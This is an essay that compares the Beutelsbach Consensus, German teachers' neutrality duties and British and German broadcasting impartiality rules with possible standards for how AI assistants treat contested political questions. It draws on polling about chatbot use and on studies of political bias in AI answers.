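# Civic education neutrality principles as a standard for AI assistants on contested politics

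## Why compare AI assistants with civics teachers?

Civic education neutrality principles are professional rules for handling political disagreement in class without recruiting pupils to the teacher's own side. The same problem now arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies build these conversational systems on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Suppose a first-time voter asks an assistant, a few weeks before polling day, whether the minimum wage should rise. The assistant could answer yes or no, set out what trade unions and employers argue, report what economists have measured, ask the voter what she earns and cares about, or decline to discuss the matter. A civics teacher asked the same question by a pupil has much the same options, and has professional norms for choosing among them.

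The best-known norms for civics teaching are German. After a 1976 conference, Hans-Georg Wehling wrote up three principles known as the Beutelsbach Consensus. The prohibition on overwhelming (*Überwältigungsverbot*) bars teachers from pushing learners to adopt desired opinions in ways that hinder independent judgement. The controversy requirement (*Kontroversitätsgebot*) means they must teach as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. The learner-interest principle requires them to enable learners to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation.

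### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of how many people use AI chatbots for information vary a good deal with the question pollsters ask. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026). Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Weeks before the 2026 midterms, 8% of adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

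*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives more detail from the same survey. Of that 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3% of U.S. adults, or roughly eight million people. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes such voters, who have an assistant research their ballot and sometimes let it decide their vote.

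Polls that ask broader questions find more use. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), 53% of US adults said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, while nearly half did so at least occasionally and 14% did so several times a week. The following April, about 56% said "never" in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), so these polls don't show the growth that Pew found for news. Other people see AI-written political text without seeking it. In a May 2026 poll of registered US voters by the newsletter caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% were likely to use Google Search, which places an AI summary above some results.

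Younger people are more likely to use chatbots for news and for help deciding how to vote. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (*From chatbots to the ballotbox*, 2026) surveyed people in Scotland, where voting starts at sixteen, in the week before the 2026 parliamentary election. Seven per cent of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. Most respondents (71%) had never used one for anything to do with the election. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

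*How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) found that 20.3% of 2,137 UK adults used chatbots as a source of political information, up from 9% in a 2024 survey with the same question. This is the steepest rise on record, but the comparison needs some care because 93% of the 2026 respondents had used a chatbot before, so the sample probably leans towards people who already like the technology.

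In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified the users' side of 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a broad definition that included questions about how a state benefit works. Most of these users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few voiced an opinion. The datasets are not representative samples of users, and one consists entirely of conversations that people chose to share. The voter with the minimum-wage question is typical because she wants help and has not stated a view that the assistant could argue with or flatter. A standard for assistants would also have to cover less obvious political work, such as drafting a letter to a member of parliament.

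### What a teacher and an assistant have in common

A teacher and an assistant both know more than the person asking. A voter who asks about the minimum wage because she has not read the research on employment will not notice if the answer leaves half of it out. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes Americans asking AI platforms the questions they once took to a librarian or an election office. Sometimes the assistant stands in for a teacher. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that 74% of 1,200 young people surveyed in Germany used AI for homework and learning, and 70% used it to look up information, compared with 43% a year earlier. Some Austrian civics lessons now teach about assistants. The lesson plans that Preisinger and Schmutzer (2026) collected in *Mit der KI in der Politischen Bildung spielen* include one on how AI reacts to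 biased prompts.

AI assistants make mistakes, as teachers do, but voters can still learn from them. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 assistant answers to news questions. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Some named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Error rates change quickly, so this figure may be out of date. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,858 people research political issues such as immigration and criminal justice, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine. Both groups ended up better informed, by almost exactly the same amount.

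The second similarity is trust, though the evidence for it is mixed. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. According to Luxton and colleagues, nearly a quarter of Scots consider AI more reliable and less biased than other sources, but 40% agree that it is biased, as do 48% of 16-to-24-year-olds, who use it heavily. People also distinguish facts from advice. Yousefi and colleagues found that respondents mostly judged the political answers they had received to be neutral and trusted most kinds of political information from AI, but not help in deciding how to vote. The comparison with teachers therefore holds better for explanations, which people take on trust, than for recommendations, which many already distrust. Explanations are not necessarily safer, though, because a reader who is wary of being told "vote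 for this party" may be less wary of how an answer describes the parties.

AI assistants most resemble civics teachers in choosing what to mention. A search engine returns a list of sources and lets the reader pick, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, as AISI points out. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), from the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, draws the same contrast, noting that chatbots supply bundled answers that already put the material in context. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is fewer than half of the chatbot users, even if everyone remembered correctly.

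An answer can be accurate and still favour a side through what it includes and leaves out. An answer on the minimum wage could cover cleaners' pay at length and never mention hiring by small cafés, or the reverse. Stephanie Brandl, who led the tests reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased*, locates political bias in choices such as which arguments a chatbot emphasises. Her team created fictional voters from the questionnaire answers of real Danish candidates and asked several models to recommend a party to each. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The favoured parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so "left-wing bias" describes the pattern poorly. A user could not have detected this pattern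 from a single conversation.

Civics teachers have reason for restraint because they know more than their students, have their students' trust, and control what comes up. The same reasons apply to an AI assistant and its users. The parallel is incomplete, since an assistant is a commercial product and most of its users are adults who never enrolled in a class.

### Neutrality, impartiality, objectivity and balance

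People who want an assistant to be "unbiased" may want any of four things.

| Concept | Meaning | Example: the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Taking no side | The assistant explains the dispute and does not say whether the wage should rise. |
| Impartiality | Treating the sides fairly | It writes an equally good speech for a supporter and for an opponent of the rise. |
| Objectivity | Following the evidence | It reports what studies of past rises found, whichever side the findings embarrass. |
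| Balance | Giving the sides equal room | It spends two paragraphs on the case for and two on the case against. |

Impartiality, neutrality, fairness, balance and objectivity are different standards, and it is easy to meet one without meeting another. A judge hears a case impartially and then finds for one party, so impartiality does not require neutrality. An assistant can also be neutral but unfair if it declines to recommend anything but describes employers' concerns only in the words of their critics. Balance conflicts with objectivity wherever the evidence is lopsided. Giving equal room to the claim that vaccines cause autism would be false balance, which presents a well-settled matter as if informed opinion were evenly divided. The minimum wage is awkward because it raises questions of both fact and value. Evidence can help answer how many jobs a given rise would eliminate, but studies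 cannot settle whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs, because that depends on what a person values.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) uses "neutrality" for something closer to impartiality in the table: an answer is neutral when people on each side agree that it fairly includes their perspective. He also sets objectivity aside as too incoherent to be useful. That is more persuasive for the half of the minimum-wage question about values, but it seems too quick for the factual half, because some answers to "how did employment change after the last rise?" are better than others.

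### How an assistant comes to answer as it does

A developer needs to do more than tell a model to be impartial, because the model's behaviour develops in stages, and at each stage the developer can instil a norm or fail to.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, adjusting it slightly after each error until it predicts well. The collection includes economics papers, party manifestos, newspaper columns and forum disputes, so the model learns to continue an argument for or against a higher minimum wage. It does not yet have a settled way of answering a voter, but it does pick up the proportions of the text it was trained on. The University of Copenhagen notes that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language and typically American sources, and Brandl's team could not say how much the chatbots have learned about Danish politics.

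The developer then has people, or other models, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and adjusts the model to make answers like it more likely. If the judges regularly prefer an answer that lays out both cases to one that says "yes, raise it", the assistant becomes more likely to lay out both cases. It also picks up any preferences the judges did not know they had. To make the target explicit, developers write a behaviour specification, which sets out principles for how the model should behave, and use it to produce examples or instruct the judges.

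Instructions at the time of use come last. A newspaper or school that builds the assistant into its own website can add instructions, usually hidden from the user, to avoid party politics. The user can ask for only one side's best case. These instructions affect the current conversation but don't change the underlying model, so the same model may be even-handed on one site and partisan on another, and testing it on one site reveals little about how it behaves on the other.

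### Trainable and checkable norms

A norm is trainable if a developer can turn it into examples of good and bad answers, or into a score. It is checkable if independent testers looking at the same behaviour agree on whether the assistant complied.

"On a contested policy, give the main arguments of each side" is fairly easy to train and to test. A developer can write sample answers, or have a grader (a person or a model that scores answers against a written rubric) award points for each argument that appears. Outsiders can test the result with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in political direction, such as a speech for a policy and a speech against it, and compare the answers. "Be fair" does worse. A company can train for it to some extent using its own staff's sense of fairness, but a tester from a trade union and one from an employers' federation may well mark the same answer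 differently. "Leave the user better able to judge for herself" is harder to train and to test, because the effect occurs in the user, possibly days later, and can't be seen in the text of the answer.

Stray proposes a checkable standard of fairness, which he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, even if it also includes other views. They then pick the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach. If one answer is approved by 80% of people who want a higher minimum wage and 50% of opponents, while a second gets 65% from both sides, researchers would pick the second. Two survey teams with good samples should get similar figures, whatever their own politics, and a developer could use the figures as a training score. The weakness is that approval measures whether people feel represented, so a side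 that holds a false belief may withhold approval from an accurate answer. Stray concedes that the results will not always be ideal, but he defends the procedure as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

A norm can pass both tests and still be a bad one. Stray gives the example of a rule that an assistant must never shift anyone's vote. Such a rule might be a response to an experiment from early 2024, in which Yujin Potter and colleagues found that conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could repeat the experiment many times and train the model to reduce the shift in voting intentions, and outsiders could run it themselves to check the result. But this training would penalise every change of mind, including one that followed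 from a good argument. A model could withhold crucial information from a voter, argue against her or lie to her and still score perfectly, as long as her opinion didn't change.

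## What does the Beutelsbach Consensus require?

The Beutelsbach Consensus is part of a conference report in which Wehling set down what he believed the rival schools of West German civic education could all accept. He was recording his own impression of a discussion, but German teachers, ministries and political parties now argue over his wording as if it were a statute.

### A quarrel over lesson plans

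In the early 1970s, West Germany was divided between two political camps of almost equal strength, which fought over civic education, among other things. According to *Politische Bildung* (2026), an anniversary journal issue from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), some theorists wanted civic education to promote emancipation and critical participation, while others wanted it to orient pupils towards existing values and institutions. The clearest example of this conflict was a dispute over new curriculum guidelines in the state of Hesse.

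Wehling (1977), in *Konsens à la Beutelsbach?*, adds a cause that has little to do with ideology. Curriculum planners had begun to break teaching goals into small steps and to insist that schools verify each one. Under the older, looser guidelines, teachers and parents could tolerate a goal they disagreed with. Once a goal became binding and testable, losing the argument over it mattered much more. Disputes over a loose norm may likewise matter more once an AI developer turns it into a training score.

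The theorists disliked what politicians made of their dispute, and they feared that Christian Democratic states would teach one kind of civics and Social Democratic states another. Siegfried Schiele of the Baden-Württemberg state agency for civic education invited them to talk on 20 November 1976. They met at Landgut Burg, an estate above the Rems valley near Beutelsbach (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens*, 2026). Nobody had told them to reach a consensus, and they passed no resolution. Wehling outlined where he thought agreement was possible, called his impressions subjective, and put a question mark in his title.

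He also gave reasons to distrust the result. The participants had talked in private and at close quarters, and their hosts were hoping for agreement, so they may have smoothed over their differences too quickly. He thought agreement was conceivable only because nobody had to settle ultimate values. He compared it with Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which people with very different world views accept as a practical compromise. Educators could share rules for the classroom and still disagree about whether democracy is a form of government or a way of life.

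That hope was first tested, and largely disappointed, at a follow-up conference in Mühlhausen in 1978, where the theorists tried to apply the principles to a lesson on the family. The question was whether teachers should present the nuclear family as the best arrangement for children, or discuss its problems and treat other arrangements as equals. *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens* (Pohl and Will, 2016) describes how the old hostilities broke out again. Rolf Schmiederer, on the left, ruled out even a minimal consensus with the conservative Klaus Hornung, and one participant seems to have gone home early. Wehling later conceded that the controversy requirement probably fits lessons that mainly convey knowledge better than lessons that also try to help people with their lives.

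The ideas predate the 1976 conference, but they became authoritative only years after it. As Pohl and Will show, a national education committee had warned against propaganda in schools in 1955, and Friedrich Minssen was using the word *Überwältigungsverbot* by 1973. For several years after the conference, even people who had attended wrote about the search for consensus without mentioning Wehling's three principles. Wolfgang Hilligen cited a "Konsens à la Beutelsbach" in 1982, without the phrase's original question mark, but such references stayed rare until a tenth-anniversary conference. Maike Hausen and Robby Geyer, in Bürger & Staat's *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), attribute the later success to a widespread need for a shared and practical basis for work. The Baden-Württemberg agency, which publishes that journal, also used the text as a defence against capture by political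 parties.

### The three principles in Wehling's wording

The prohibition on overwhelming forbids teachers to catch pupils off guard, "by whatever means", to instil desired opinions, and so to hinder them from reaching an independent judgement. Wehling's verb, *überrumpeln*, suggests an ambush. A teacher breaks the rule by bypassing a pupil's judgement, so a pupil who changes her mind after hearing several sides has not been overwhelmed. A lesson containing only true statements can still break the rule, since "whatever means" covers true statements too.

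Wehling took the phrase about independent judgement from Minssen, who had listed the means he had in mind: conditioning, intimidation, talking people into things, playing on their emotions, and distorting or truncating the facts. Wehling draws the line between civic education and indoctrination at this point. Near the end of his report he asks where indoctrination begins, but he gives teachers no threshold and only refers readers to two sample lessons in the same book.

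The controversy requirement follows from the same concern. Wehling argues that a teacher who drops standpoints, withholds options or leaves alternatives undiscussed is already on the way to indoctrination. Omission therefore counts as much as advocacy, so a minimum wage lesson made up entirely of accurate facts about cleaners' pay could breach the requirement. Wehling offers no test for what counts as controversial.

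Short summaries of the Consensus usually leave out the next two remarks. In the first, Wehling asks whether teachers shouldn't also have a corrective function, giving particular emphasis to standpoints that are unfamiliar to pupils because of their political and social backgrounds. He puts this as a question, but a teacher who answers yes can't simply give each side equal time. Children from trade-union households might need to hear more about a café owner's costs, and café owners' children more about the union's case, so the two lessons would look biased in opposite directions if judged by time alone.

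The other remark concerns the teacher's own political opinion, which Wehling says becomes "relatively uninteresting" because opposing views get their turn in the lesson anyway. His example is the teacher's understanding of democracy, which he considers unproblematic whatever it is. Nothing here requires teachers to hide or announce their views, which is a separate debate. Compliance depends on how the lesson treats the dispute, whatever the teacher's own politics. Even a teacher with no political opinions can fail by using a one-sided textbook.

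The learner-interest principle requires that pupils learn to act on their own interests as well as receive fair information, so a perfectly balanced lecture could satisfy the rest of the Consensus and still fail this principle. Wehling says the principle puts a very strong emphasis on "operational" skills. In the minimum-wage lesson, that might mean working out who sets the rate, when they next review it, and how an apprentice could get a hearing. Critics had complained that a stress on skills let theorists avoid correcting their own political content. Wehling replied that he was looking for a minimal consensus, not a maximal one. He also concluded that schools should teach at least two hours of politics a week throughout secondary school and give pupils' independent work priority over instruction.

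This is also the principle that people agreed on least. Pohl and Will wonder whether there is any consensus on it at all. Some theorists understand "interests" in a pluralist sense, as the competing claims of many groups, and others in a Marxist sense. They also disagree about whether schools should only make pupils able to act politically or also make them willing to. Another difficulty is that a pupil who pursues only her own interests is not obviously a good citizen. Luxembourg's centre for civic education, the Zentrum fir politesch Bildung, has adopted the Consensus, but its director Schoentgen (2017) has pupils analyse their own interests "or the general interest", which Wehling did not include.

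### What binds teachers by law

The Consensus has no legal force. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt describes its standing as the "basic law of civic education" as pure convention. The main legal duties come from section 33 of the *Beamtenstatusgesetz*, the federal law on state civil servants, which covers the many German teachers who have that status. Section 33(1) requires them to serve the whole people, not a party, and to do their work impartially and justly. In its guidance for schools, the city of Munich derives a duty of party-political neutrality from this paragraph (Landeshauptstadt München, 2024).

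The second paragraph requires teachers, in their own political activity, to show the moderation and restraint that their position demands. Teachers on ordinary employment contracts instead come under a collective agreement, which requires them to affirm the free democratic basic order through their whole conduct, according to a paper from the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag). The paper also points to Bavarian school law for rules on political neutrality in lessons.

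State authorities describe these duties in different words. Guidance from Freistaat Sachsen, the state of Saxony, uses the term "neutrality duty" but explains that teachers may still express their own political opinions in class. They may also criticise a party's aims and policies, provided they observe the recognised principles of civic education, including the Consensus. A handout from the Bildungsserver Berlin-Brandenburg, an official education website, notes that "neutrality requirement" is not itself a legal term and that Brandenburg's constitution does not require schools to be neutral about values. The two documents differ more in wording than in substance, but a teacher who reads only the heading of the Saxon guidance may think the rule is stricter than it is.

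Public bodies can also make the convention binding by contract. Hamburg, for example, attaches the full text, *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens im Wortlaut*, to a cooperation agreement. Wehling did not write his text for that purpose, and parts of it would be hard to enforce, such as the sentence that begins by asking whether teachers should have a corrective function.

### The dispute over a "neutrality duty"

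Wehling does not use the word "neutral" in any of the three principles. The idea that they demand neutrality became a public issue in 2018, when the Hamburg parliamentary group of the AfD, a radical-right party, set up an online platform called "Neutrale Schulen" (Neutral Schools). AfD groups in other states copied it. Lösch, a political scientist in Cologne, describes the platform as an invitation to parents and pupils to denounce teachers who criticised the AfD, which the party justified by claiming that the Consensus requires neutrality. According to Ihle's bachelor's thesis at Potsdam, the party said that it wanted to help people challenge breaches within their own school, offered to forward unresolved cases to the education authority, and presented the platform as a defence of free speech. Opponents replied that it would intimidate teachers into silence.

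Under Wehling's wording, a teacher can criticise a party without breaching the Consensus, provided she also presents the party's own case and pupils who support it have a real chance to answer. Any party would be justified in complaining if either condition were not met, but it would need evidence about a whole lesson or series of lessons, not just a report of one hostile remark.

Pressure also came from governments. Hentges and Lösch (2024) quote a circular in which the government of North Rhine-Westphalia told state employees that the public watches even more carefully before elections whether they are neutral and restrained. The circular unsettled staff, and the state's teachers' union and civic education association answered that a school is not a neutral place.

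That answer usually rests on the argument that the constitution commits schools to particular values. GDSU (2024), a learned society for the teaching of general studies in primary schools, cites Article 1 of the Basic Law, which binds public institutions to human rights, and concludes that schools owe pupils the democratic education needed to protect those rights. The Brandenburgische Landeszentrale für politische Bildung, Brandenburg's agency for civic education, says that a school's mission expressly includes conveying democratic values. Kenner and Szukala go furthest, arguing in *Die Illusion der Neutralität* that teachers undermine civic education when they cite the Consensus as a reason to stay out of conflicts over the far right. They call for a transparent and considered partisanship for democracy.

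German law requires teachers to be neutral between parties, at least in the sense that they may not use their office to campaign, but not to be neutral about human dignity or free elections. The hard cases arise when a party's programme conflicts with constitutional values, because a teacher who defends those values is also criticising the party.

Wehling's report supports both sides of this argument. He thought agreement was needed only on the validity of the Basic Law, and he considered attempts to change substantial parts of it legitimate. This counts against treating every radical proposal as unacceptable. But he also observed that West German politics, unlike Italy's, had no influential extremes, so all the schools of civic education already shared an unspoken sense of what was politically permissible. He also recorded that nobody at Beutelsbach had discussed prejudice. He left open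 whether a teacher should accept prejudice as one more controversial opinion and, if not, where justified judgement ends and prejudice begins, questions that were less pressing then than they are now.

### What teachers know of it

Both Brandenburg handouts report that the neutrality debate has left some teachers unsure of what they may do. Teachers who have never studied the Consensus cannot easily judge what people claim in its name, and teachers of subjects other than civics need to know it too. Kretschmann (2023), in *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens als Teil des Professionswissens von Deutsch-Lehrkräften*, treats it as part of the professional knowledge of teachers of German. Their lessons regularly deal with political questions through literature, films and non-fiction texts, and they often choose controversial topics for debate practice.

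Oberle, Ivens and Leunig (2018), in *Grenzenlose Toleranz?*, studied both how teachers understand the Consensus and how they deal with extremism in class. It makes sense to study these together because competing readings of the Consensus lead to different lessons on extremism. But surveys of teachers' knowledge and attitudes can't establish whether pupils get what the Consensus promises them, since a teacher can recite all three principles and still leave out half of a dispute without noticing.

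### The Frankfurt Declaration

The AfD complained that teachers take sides. Some critics on the left worry about nearly the opposite, that even-handed lessons leave existing inequalities of power undisturbed. The *Frankfurt Declaration* (Eis, Lösch, Schröder and colleagues, 2015) sets out six principles for a "critical-emancipatory" civic education. It never mentions the Beutelsbach Consensus, so its criticism of the Consensus is implicit. The German original, the *Frankfurter Erklärung* (2015), comes closer to naming it by promising learners protection from *Überwältigung*, the Beutelsbach word for overwhelming.

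Their argument starts from the unequal distribution of power and resources, which affects which problems the public discusses and whose voices count. If teachers present as controversial only what politicians and scholars already argue about, they leave out whatever those groups overlook. Documenting a range of positions is therefore not enough, because some of them resemble each other or are already influential. Teaching controversy should also bring out underlying conflicts and make the positions of excluded and disadvantaged people visible. A further part of the argument is that civic education should open up ways of changing the existing order, individually and collectively.

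In the minimum-wage lesson, a teacher could present the employers' federation and the trade unions fairly and believe she had met the controversy requirement, even if neither account included cleaners who belong to no union. A teacher who followed the Declaration would have the class ask who is missing and why. This is a gap in the Beutelsbach wording. Wehling's suggested corrective function doesn't fill it, because it adjusts for what a particular class has not heard at home, and the cleaners may be missing from public debate altogether. The charge applies much less to the learner-interest principle, which already requires schools to help pupils influence their situation.

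The Declaration has its own weakness, which is that somebody has to decide which positions are unjustly excluded and which have simply failed to persuade people. Supporters of a far-right party may well say that their views are unjustly excluded. The Declaration's safeguard is that educators should disclose their own position and so open it to criticism. Keßler (2025), who compares the Declaration with the Consensus in *Politische Bildung zwischen Apokalypse und Alltag*, doubts that good intentions are enough. She warns that teaching intended as critical can itself become dogmatic when educators start to distinguish the right attitude from "false consciousness". A pupil who disagrees with such a teacher risks being told that she has misunderstood her own interests, which is hard to reconcile with independent judgement.

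### The fiftieth anniversary

By 2026 people with very different aims were appealing to the Consensus. Engartner and Bürgel (2026), in *Ein Kompass für die sozioökonomische Bildung*, invoke it against business lobbies that supply schools with free teaching materials. They argue that the Consensus requires economic topics to be presented critically and from several perspectives, and that such materials make this harder. Many civic educators worry more about another use, described by the bpb, in which people appeal to the Consensus to have extremist positions pass as legitimate opinion. The bpb sees no prospect of a new consensus.

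Several contributors to the anniversary issue of Bürger & Staat want to restate the principles or add to them. Jana Sämann writes about how political actors use the Consensus to support a supposed neutrality requirement. Tanjev Schultz draws on journalism theory to propose a requirement to take a stand, a ban on destructiveness and an orientation towards the common good. Inken Heldt considers the Consensus in the age of AI. The editor, Maike Hausen, explains that the principles are open to discussion again because conspiracy theories, populist polarisation and digital platforms have changed the conditions civic educators work in.

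Other critics see the revisions as the danger. *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), published by NachDenkSeiten, a campaigning website hostile to current German security policy, argues that reinterpretation is turning the Consensus into its opposite. It claims that a text that protected pupils from indoctrination now helps to suppress criticism of the government, the EU and NATO. The motive it alleges is speculative, and the scholars who propose changes mostly say they want to defend democracy against its enemies.

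However, the worry about weaker protection does not depend on that motive. Requiring teachers to take a stand makes their own positions important again, whereas Wehling had thought them relatively uninteresting. Partisanship for democracy also needs a definition of democracy, and Wehling's compromise worked by leaving that definition open. A teacher who sincerely regards a tougher asylum policy as undemocratic could feel obliged to oppose it in class, even though many democrats support it. Kenner and Szukala's condition that partisanship be transparent helps because pupils can see that the teacher is taking a side, but it helps less if the same teacher marks their essays.

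Defenders of the revisions can answer that the old wording relied on a shared sense of what was politically permissible, which Wehling himself noticed, and that this shared sense has since broken down. Both sides can therefore quote him accurately. *Der fruchtbare Dissens um den Beutelsbacher Konsens* treats this disagreement as a strength, arguing that the principles are close to truisms and that their value lies in the debate over how to read them. That is plausible for teachers, who can argue with colleagues and adjust to their class. But a company training an assistant on the Consensus has to decide which reading its graders will reward.

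## How is impartiality enforced in broadcasting and schools?

No one fines teachers for breaching the Beutelsbach Consensus, so German educators can keep debating what it means. Regulators and courts that enforce fairness norms have to interpret those norms case by case. When someone complains that a programme was one-sided, the regulator or court must decide how much of the broadcaster's output to examine and how much allowance to make for the type of programme. The losing side can often challenge the decision.

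### What "due" adds to impartiality

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, oversees commercial television and radio as well as the BBC. Section Five of its Broadcasting Code, *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions*, defines impartiality as favouring neither side. "Due" means appropriate to the programme's subject and type, so a broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time or include every argument. The standard also varies with the channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has told them about the content beforehand.

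The BBC's current Editorial Guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025, and they place impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Their *Impartiality* section defines "due" much as Ofcom does and also mentions "signposting", meaning anything that tells the audience what kind of content to expect. Under either definition, a news bulletin about the minimum wage has to treat employers and unions fairly. A documentary in which a cleaner argues for a rise can spend most of its hour on her case if the broadcaster labels it a personal view, but the opposing arguments must still appear there or in a linked programme. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant for a speech in favour of the rise expects to get only one side, so a one-sided speech could still be duly impartial.

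British law bars a broadcaster from airing its own opinions on political controversies. Ofcom's Code lets presenters outside the news express theirs, provided the broadcaster adequately represents other views. The BBC's own rules also require staff to consult the Chief Adviser Politics in advance about any one-off programme that expresses a single view on a controversial subject.

### Balance across a series

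On most political matters, a broadcaster can achieve due impartiality within one programme or over a "series of programmes taken as a whole". To count as a series under the Code, the programmes must run on the same service, have an editorial link, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and address a similar audience. A drama about a strike followed by a debate about the drama could qualify. The broadcaster should normally tell viewers about the link on air. Under these rules, it can't defend a one-sided programme by pointing to an unrelated one from the previous year.

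The rules are stricter for major political controversies and major matters of current public policy. Each programme, or a set of clearly linked and timely programmes, must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight.

These conditions would prevent an AI developer from defending an assistant as balanced overall if it argued for a higher minimum wage with one user and against it with another. Neither user sees the other's conversation or is told that it exists, so the two answers are not a series under the British definition. The unit being judged can be adapted, however. For the BBC's online material, Ofcom proposed replacing "a programme" with "an online item" and adjusting the definition of a series to match.

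Ofcom fined the Russian state broadcaster RT £200,000 in 2019 over programmes on subjects such as the Salisbury poisoning and the war in Syria. According to the law firm Wiggin, RT used a broader version of the same defence, arguing that its viewers already knew the dominant account from other media and came to RT for the Russian perspective. Ofcom had refused to count what viewers might have heard elsewhere, because a broadcaster should not try to achieve impartiality by implicit means alone. The Court of Appeal dismissed RT's appeal in 2021. By the same reasoning, an assistant could not leave out the employers' case just because newspapers print it every week.

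### How Ofcom decides a complaint

Viewers can complain directly to Ofcom about a commercial channel, but they normally have to complain to the BBC first about BBC programmes. If Ofcom sees a possible breach, it asks the broadcaster to comment, sends it a preliminary view and considers its reply before publishing a decision. In its guidance on Section Five, Ofcom (2024) tells broadcasters that it considers each case on its facts.

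Ofcom's ruling *Martin Daubney (standing in for Laurence Fox)* shows how the regulator enforces impartiality. On 16 June 2023 Daubney, a stand-in presenter on the news and opinion channel GB News, gave his own views on immigration and asylum policy and interviewed Richard Tice, who then led the Reform Party. After one viewer complained, Ofcom first decided that small boats crossing the English Channel had made immigration policy a major political controversy, so the stricter rules applied. It then considered whether the programme had included a wide enough range of significant views and given them due weight. Ofcom found a breach because Tice had faced too little challenge and the few alternative views that came up had been dismissed.

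Daubney could have expressed the same opinions and chosen the same guest without a breach if the programme had also given a serious hearing to people who disagreed. Mentioning their views would not have been enough. A grader that awards an assistant a point for each argument that appears can miss this problem, because an answer can include both sides' arguments but dismiss one side's without seriously considering them.

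The range of views also has to extend beyond one party. Wiggin describes a GB News programme in which two sitting Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, shortly before the 2023 Spring Budget. It drew more than 40 complaints. Ofcom also found this programme in breach, because the discussion overwhelmingly reflected different strands of Conservative opinion.

In February 2025 the High Court quashed two Ofcom decisions against GB News programmes presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, because Ofcom had applied rules for news programmes to current affairs programmes. Conversations with an AI assistant are harder to classify than television programmes, because a single conversation can begin as a news summary, turn into homework help and end with a draft letter to an MP. Somebody would need to decide whether the same standard applies throughout.

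### Germany's test of the whole programme

The Interstate Media Treaty (*MStV*) between the German states sets duties for public and private broadcasters. Schumacher and Buttler (2026) reprint the rule for public broadcasters in *Schwerpunktbereichsklausur Nationales Medienrecht*, a model exam answer for law students. Public broadcasters must provide independent, factual, truthful and comprehensive information. They should also respect objectivity and impartiality, and present as wide a range of topics and opinions as possible in a balanced way. Private broadcasters have lighter duties. They must broadly express the diversity of opinion, their general-interest channels must give important political and social groups an appropriate say, and no single channel may influence public opinion in a highly unbalanced way.

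Some households try to enforce the public broadcasters' duties by refusing to pay the broadcasting fee. Every household owes €18.36 a month, whether or not anyone watches. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*, describes a claimant who argued that she owed nothing because public broadcasters were an instrument of state power over public opinion. A Bavarian court rejected her case without examining the programmes, reasoning that the chance to watch them justified the fee. On 15 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back.

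Its judgment does not give individuals a right to withhold the fee over bad programmes. But the fee becomes constitutionally doubtful if public broadcasting "grossly" fails to provide diverse and balanced content. The deficits must be evident and regular over a long period, across the combined television, radio and online output of all public broadcasters. A lower court that finds such a failure cannot strike down the fee and must refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

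The court set the threshold high because the constitution protects broadcasters' freedom to plan their programmes, and because diversity and balance are goals nobody can reach exactly. Schumacher and Buttler explain that some lower courts had gone further and declined to assess programmes at all, partly because they lacked workable criteria. The Federal Administrative Court replied that judges can recognise an evident failure. Some legal scholars would still leave broadcasters a margin of judgement that courts could not review.

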